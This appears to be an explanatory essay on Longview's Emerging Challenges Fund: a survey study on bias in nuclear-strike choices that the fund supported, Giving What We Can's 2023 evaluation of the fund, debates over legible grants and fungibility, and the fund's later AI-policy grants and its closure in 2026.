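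In *Vladimir Putin and the Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Slovic and McDermott described two of the biases that concern them. Psychic numbing means that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of deaths, so two million deaths don't feel twenty times as bad as 100,000. The prominence effect leads people to make a hard choice based on the one consideration that is easiest to defend, which for governments is often national security. Slovic also reported an early result from a study in progress, in which more people supported a nuclear strike when they could choose between two targets.

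The full study, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026), came out three years later. It surveyed 2,957 American adults online in September and October 2024. Participants read about a war with Iran that the United States was expected to win, in most versions with the loss of between 100 and 40,000 American troops. They could continue the ground war or end it with a nuclear bomb. Half were told the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and the other half were told two million. Later in the survey, everyone chose again with both bombs available.

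Support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6% to 40.0% among those who had first considered only the larger bomb, once they could choose the smaller one. Some who had preferred the ground war now thought 100,000 deaths looked acceptable compared with two million, and one called it "kind of like a bargain".

That rise alone does not prove bias, because a person can consistently reject a bomb that kills two million people and accept one that kills 100,000. In the other group, 31.6% had accepted the smaller bomb when it was the only one on offer. The second round provides better evidence, because both groups then had the same three options. In the group that had started with the larger bomb, 40.0% chose a nuclear strike, against 32.2% in the group that had started with the smaller one. The order of the options should not have mattered, but it apparently changed the answers of about one person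 in thirteen.

The result applies most directly to members of the public answering a hypothetical question. A president would have advisers and far more at stake, but perhaps only minutes to decide. Slovic and colleagues point out that real advisers may also present nuclear options on a scale from smaller to larger. They recommend that the list always include a serious non-nuclear option and that the procedure guarantee time for dissent.

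Daniel Post, who co-wrote the study, used to train the officers who advise on nuclear strikes at US Strategic Command. In NTI's *The Human Biases Behind Nuclear Decisions*, he argued for requiring the president to consult widely before any nuclear use that isn't urgent. About 70% of all the choices in the survey were for continuing the ground war, but the article wrongly reports that the smaller bomb was the most common choice in every version.

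In its report for 2024, Longview summarised this grant as "Protected nuclear decisions from bias". That was the aim of the research, but the researchers had only recently collected their answers. They have since produced good evidence of a bias and sensible proposals for guarding against it, though these would protect actual decisions only if a government adopted them.

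## How the grantmaking was judged and why the fund closed

Carnegie took about two years to publish its findings on nuclear escalation, and the survey on nuclear decisions took longer, so anyone deciding in 2023 whether to give to the fund needed another way to judge it. Giving What We Can (GWWC), which had been recommending the fund to donors, published an assessment that November of whether to keep doing so. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, concluded that it should, though he had little time and could see only part of the evidence.

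### What GWWC checked

GWWC allowed about 10 researcher-days for each organisation it evaluated, or one working week for two people. Planning and internal discussion took up much of that time. Its researchers had some experience of grantmaking in this field but no deep expertise. Three reviewers from the charity advisers Founders Pledge and Effective Giving commented on a draft, and Townsend wanted to bring experts in earlier next time.

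He read almost the whole internal case for several of the fund's grants. For the rest, he saw only what Longview had told donors, which generally covered fewer considerations. He also saw some or all of the reasoning for six other grants or possible grants that Longview had investigated outside the fund.

GWWC had an obvious conflict of interest in evaluating the fund. It had started the fund, chosen Longview to run it and written its public reports, and GWWC and Longview were both projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. GWWC gave up its role in the fund's communications partway through the evaluation, which made later evaluations easier to trust but didn't remove the conflict from this one. Townsend disclosed all this prominently.

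The label "top-rated fund" may also suggest a higher standard than GWWC applied. GWWC had at first asked whether an evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities. When outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim this, GWWC said it meant only that it knew of no clearly better option among those it had evaluated. In global catastrophic risk, it had evaluated only two funds, this one and the Long-Term Future Fund.

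### What it found

Townsend was surprised by how many experts Longview could call on, and he saw that they had argued for and against particular grants. Longview's files usually included the main premises, the case against the grant and the reasons for thinking that case was weaker. But he saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly but not funded, so he could say little about how it turned projects down.

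Of the fund's grants, Townsend checked in most depth the one for which Longview consulted two independent advisers. Longview also had confidential reasons for thinking that this fund was the right one to pay for it. Townsend had to take the technical premises on trust, so he could confirm that Longview had argued the case well but not that the grant was a good one.

A grant that Longview had made outside the fund several years earlier provides better evidence. GWWC knew the recipient, and Longview had made concrete forecasts of how it would perform. Longview's follow-up documents did not check those forecasts comprehensively, so Townsend compared the forecasts with public information and found that the recipient had met or exceeded them. This is one grant, and Longview's notes on the people involved contained no negative points, but it is the only case he describes in which someone compared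 Longview's predictions with what happened.

The amount of written reasoning in Longview's investigations also varied a lot, and at least one investigation hardly discussed how large the grant should be. Townsend could not tell whether Longview had done less work on some grants or had only shared less of it. He did not think the variation was necessarily bad, because the larger grants tended to have more reasoning behind them.

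The patchy forecasting seems more serious. Staff could choose whether to make forecasts, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. A grantmaker that does this mostly reviews projects it still likes, so it learns least from its mistakes. Carnegie's workshops, for example, produced less useful recommendations than Longview had expected. Finding this out helps a grantmaker assess its own judgement, whether or not it wants to fund Carnegie again.

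Townsend also questioned the lack of a common score or a fixed bar for funding, which several other evaluators had, including the Long-Term Future Fund. Longview persuaded him that its informal ranking was enough for now, and said it would consider a change if it began making many more grants. Informal ranking is reasonable for a small team choosing among a dozen projects, but it means outsiders can't check whether the last grant in a round was nearly as good as the first, or whether standards slipped when donations rose.

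In almost every case where Townsend could see the internal reasoning, Longview had considered possible harms or the case against the grant, but GWWC's public reports to donors left this out. He blamed GWWC for much of the omission, since it had written the reports, and said they were of limited use to donors who wanted to understand why the grants were made. The Long-Term Future Fund published less about its grants but was more even-handed.

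A donor who found no objections to the Harvard or ARC Evals grants in the August 2023 report therefore could not conclude that Longview had none. Townsend urged Longview to do better when it took over the reports. Longview published a list of the 2023 grants with its report for 2024. None of the list's eight one-line results mentions a disappointment, though a single line leaves little room for one.

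### Are the best grants too hard to explain?

On the day the fund launched, the forecaster Nuño Sempere questioned its preference for legible grants. In a comment on the announcement by Townsend and colleagues, he asked whether the best opportunities would be legible enough to qualify, and said he suspected they might not be. If he was right, the fund would be giving up some of the most valuable projects to attract more donors.

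A commenter called Linch replied that the drawback was smaller than it looked, because skilled grantmakers can recognise an excellent project that is hard to explain and pass it to another funder. Sempere called this a good point, and Townsend made the same argument. Caleb, from EA Funds, added that such projects already had good funding options in his own organisation, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, and in a programme run by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

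Referring a project to another funder protects it only if that funder has money. FTX went bankrupt three months later, which removed one of Caleb's two options. Referral also does less for the donor. If the hard-to-explain projects are better, a donor who gives to a fund that avoids them is still paying for the second-best ones, even if another funder supports the best.

Townsend partly conceded this at the time. He thought he might share Sempere's intuition that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's small grants were more cost-effective than the new fund's typical grant would be. But he expected some organisations to prefer money from a fund that had many donors and publicly justified each grant. He had also looked through two large funders' grants databases and thought that much of their spending in this field went to work that was easy enough to explain, so the new fund would have plenty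 to choose from.

By November 2023, Townsend had dropped this doubt. He wrote in a footnote to the evaluation that he now understood both funds better, but he did not say what specifically had changed his mind or claim that legible grants were better. The evaluation still warns that favoring legible grants can reduce cost-effectiveness and that the fund is a poor fit for donors who expect the best projects to be obscure.

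### What a donation pays for

The other dispute is about fungibility. If a large funder gives a charity less because the fund has given it more, part of the donor's money has in effect gone elsewhere.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large funder plans to give a charity $300,000. The fund then gives the same charity $100,000, and the large funder responds by giving $80,000 less. The charity ends up with $320,000, which is $20,000 more than it would have had, and the large funder has $80,000 to spend elsewhere. The fund's report would correctly list a $100,000 grant, but in effect the fund's donors paid for $20,000 of the charity's work and $80,000 of whatever the large funder chose next.

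How much this matters depends on how good the donor thinks that next choice is. If a dollar there does as much good as a dollar at the charity, the donor has lost nothing. If it does half as much good, the $100,000 does as much good as $60,000 spent at the charity. A donor who thinks the large funder's other projects are worthless would count only $20,000 of the gift as useful, and would do better to find a charity the funder does not support.

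Townsend and colleagues accepted at the launch that major funders would often react this way. They regarded the freed money as a benefit, but warned that people who disagreed with Longview's and Open Philanthropy's priorities might not want to donate. They hoped the fund would eventually find more projects of its own. They also argued that extra money helps even when funders shift it around, because it lets them accept projects that would otherwise fall just short. As evidence of unmet need, they pointed out that FTX's Future Fund had accepted only 4% of applications in its 2022 round.

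This answer works for donors who trust the large funders, but it fits poorly with the fund's promise of legibility. In the example, most of the donor's effect comes through a grant that the fund never describes. The fund might free money from Longview's major donors, among other funders, and Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* noted that many of Longview's recommendations to those donors were not public. Someone who chose the fund to understand where the money went could therefore end up supporting work they would never hear about.

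Fungibility is also why Townsend looked at Longview's grants outside the fund. He was confident that Longview coordinated thoughtfully with other funders. He saw references to times when Longview and another funder had agreed how much each should give, but he did not check any detailed example directly.

The Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics (CCDD) received $80,000 from the fund and $190,000 from Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder. The fund therefore gave about 30% of the $270,000 total. Open Philanthropy recommended its grant to Harvard to support the centre and did not name a narrower purpose. Its page on the grant has no date, but its list of grants shows this one among several labelled 2023, including one for a summit that January, so it probably came some months before the fund's grant.

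If that order is right, Open Philanthropy cannot have cut its $190,000 grant because of the fund's. The fund could have displaced Open Philanthropy's money only later, if Open Philanthropy took the $80,000 into account when it next considered supporting CCDD. CCDD might also have been able to use the earlier grant for the research director's salary, which the fund went on to support. But CCDD told Longview that it would struggle to find the salary money elsewhere, which is some evidence that it had other plans for the $190,000.

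The same list includes, near the CCDD grant, grants for research on egg alternatives and for better air quality in South Asia. If displacement does happen, a donor who cares only about pandemics would want to know whether the freed money would stay in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity budget.

### Why GWWC recommended two funds

Townsend compared the Longtermism Fund with the obvious alternative, the Long-Term Future Fund, which backed smaller and newer projects and spent more of its money on AI. Longview made fewer and larger grants, so it could spend more time on each.

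Townsend thought Longview had the better process, with less room for improvement, but that a dollar given to the Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to reach a project nobody else would have funded. He did not think either point settled which fund did more good. A careful investigation is worth less if another funder would have made the grant anyway, and a project may lack other funders because it is weak.

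He found no justifiable reason to put a donor's next dollar in one fund over the other, so GWWC recommended both. It also split its own new Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them, because it could not rank them rather than because it had found them equally good. GWWC did not expect its money to strain either grantmaker, since the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview as a whole had each shown it could grant millions of dollars a year.

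The recommendation brought Longview's fund substantial money. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists transfers to it totaling roughly $1 million between early 2024 and June 2026, about 30% of what Longview says the fund granted in its lifetime. Giving What We Can seems never to have evaluated the fund again. In early 2026, it still based its recommendation on the 2023 findings, so it relied on about 10 days of research for more than two years.

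### From the handover to the closure

On 28 November 2023, GWWC told past donors that Longview was taking over the fund, which would now be called the Emerging Challenges Fund. Townsend said the grantmaking would not materially change, but the following year's grants were quite different.

The 2024 grants came to about $1.29 million, against $732,000 the year before. Longview Philanthropy gave $733,000 of this, or 57%, to six civil society organisations in the European Union. Officials had invited them to help draft the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act, which sets out how companies can meet the law's requirements for general-purpose AI models. The other recipients were:

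- the Council on Strategic Risks, with $210,000 for promoting non-nuclear deterrence;
- the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with $150,000 for placing technical experts in government;
- the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, with $150,000 for advice on biosecurity and AI policy;
- Pacific Forum, with $50,000 for unofficial talks between the United States and China.

Longview said it made the European grants because the work was important and easy to explain, the groups needed money quickly, and they had to remain credibly independent of any single interest group. The last reason is the fund's old argument for having many donors, which had hardly featured in the 2023 grants. The argument is strong here because a group that helps write rules for AI companies is easier to discredit if one rich backer funds it. A pooled fund solves only part of the problem, because one organisation still decides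 who gets the money even if thousands of people supply it.

Longview Philanthropy reported in *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (November 2025) that 2,171 donors had contributed $1.5 million that year, an average of about $690 each. The donor count may be a running total, because Longview later reported only "more than 2,000" donors since 2022. The fund made six grants in 2025 to support AI policy in the United States and Europe, talks between the United States and China, and research on what AI systems can do, including whether they could make biological weapons easier to build.

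Longview was then asking for donations to spend in 2026, but the fund had become a small part of its work. Longview had directed more than $50 million in 2025, over 30 times what the fund raised. It mainly offered private funds to people giving more than $100,000. It reported on these directly to the donors, which allowed it to back riskier or confidential projects. The public fund required Longview to find projects it could explain publicly, and brought in much less money.

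Longview Philanthropy announced the closure the next year. It said that running a public fund across several causes "requires sustained time and attention", and that its comparative advantage was in advising major donors. The 2025 figures make this explanation believable. Longview did not say that the grants had disappointed it, and it kept its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund open to the public through GWWC's website.

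Donations already on their way could be included in a last round of grants if GWWC received them by 30 September 2026. Longview planned to publish a final grant report before the end of the year. The closing notice does not name the recipients of the last round.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed at about the same time. Its managers wanted to do other work, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and other funders had entered the field since it began in 2017. The managers kept control of about $2.8 million of the remaining money and gave about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds said the new fund would support biosecurity and nuclear work only where that work overlaps with AI, so it does not replace what Longview's fund offered.

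GWWC had lost both of the funds it recommended in this field. It approached eight possible replacements in 2026, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for an evaluation, as GWWC's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains. GWWC expected to finish that evaluation by December and to assess others in early 2027. Longview had suggested GWWC's Risks and Resilience Fund to its former donors as an alternative, but had not evaluated it in depth. GWWC will hold at least part of what these donors give to that fund from October 2026 until it has finished the 2027 evaluations.
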